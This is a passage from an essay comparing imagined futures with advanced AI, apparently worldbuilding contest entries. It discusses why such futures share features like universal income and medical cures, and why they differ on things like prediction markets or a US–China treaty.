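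A contest entry by the futurist David Wood offers a small test of this explanation, because he wrote about the same world in two formats. In *Timeline to 2045*, on the blog dw2 (2022), he answers the institute's question about how AGI had stayed safe by describing a global project based on principles from his book *Vital Foresight*. In one of his short stories, a woman whose last pregnancy was in the 1990s proposes having a baby in an artificial womb, and the man she asks struggles to reply. Childbearing came up when the format called for a day in somebody's life. This one case suggests that some gaps come from the forms authors fill in rather than from a lack of imagination.

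Some agreement may reflect real limits on any such world. If machines do nearly all the work and people still live comfortably, people must get goods through something other than wages, such as public dividends, private investments, charity or a system without money. This helps explain why so many worlds have an income without work, but not why so many include a universal payment. Hanson starts from similar competition between machines and people, but his humans live on their investments, which would be much worse for anyone who had none.

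A similar argument supports including cures, since people would probably use cheap research to fight disease whatever else they did with it. Public workshops also asked for better medical care and a wide share of the wealth from AI, so those wishes aren't limited to a small group of writers. No comparable constraint requires prediction markets or a treaty between America and China. *A Bright Winter* avoids disaster without such a treaty because the technology stalls.
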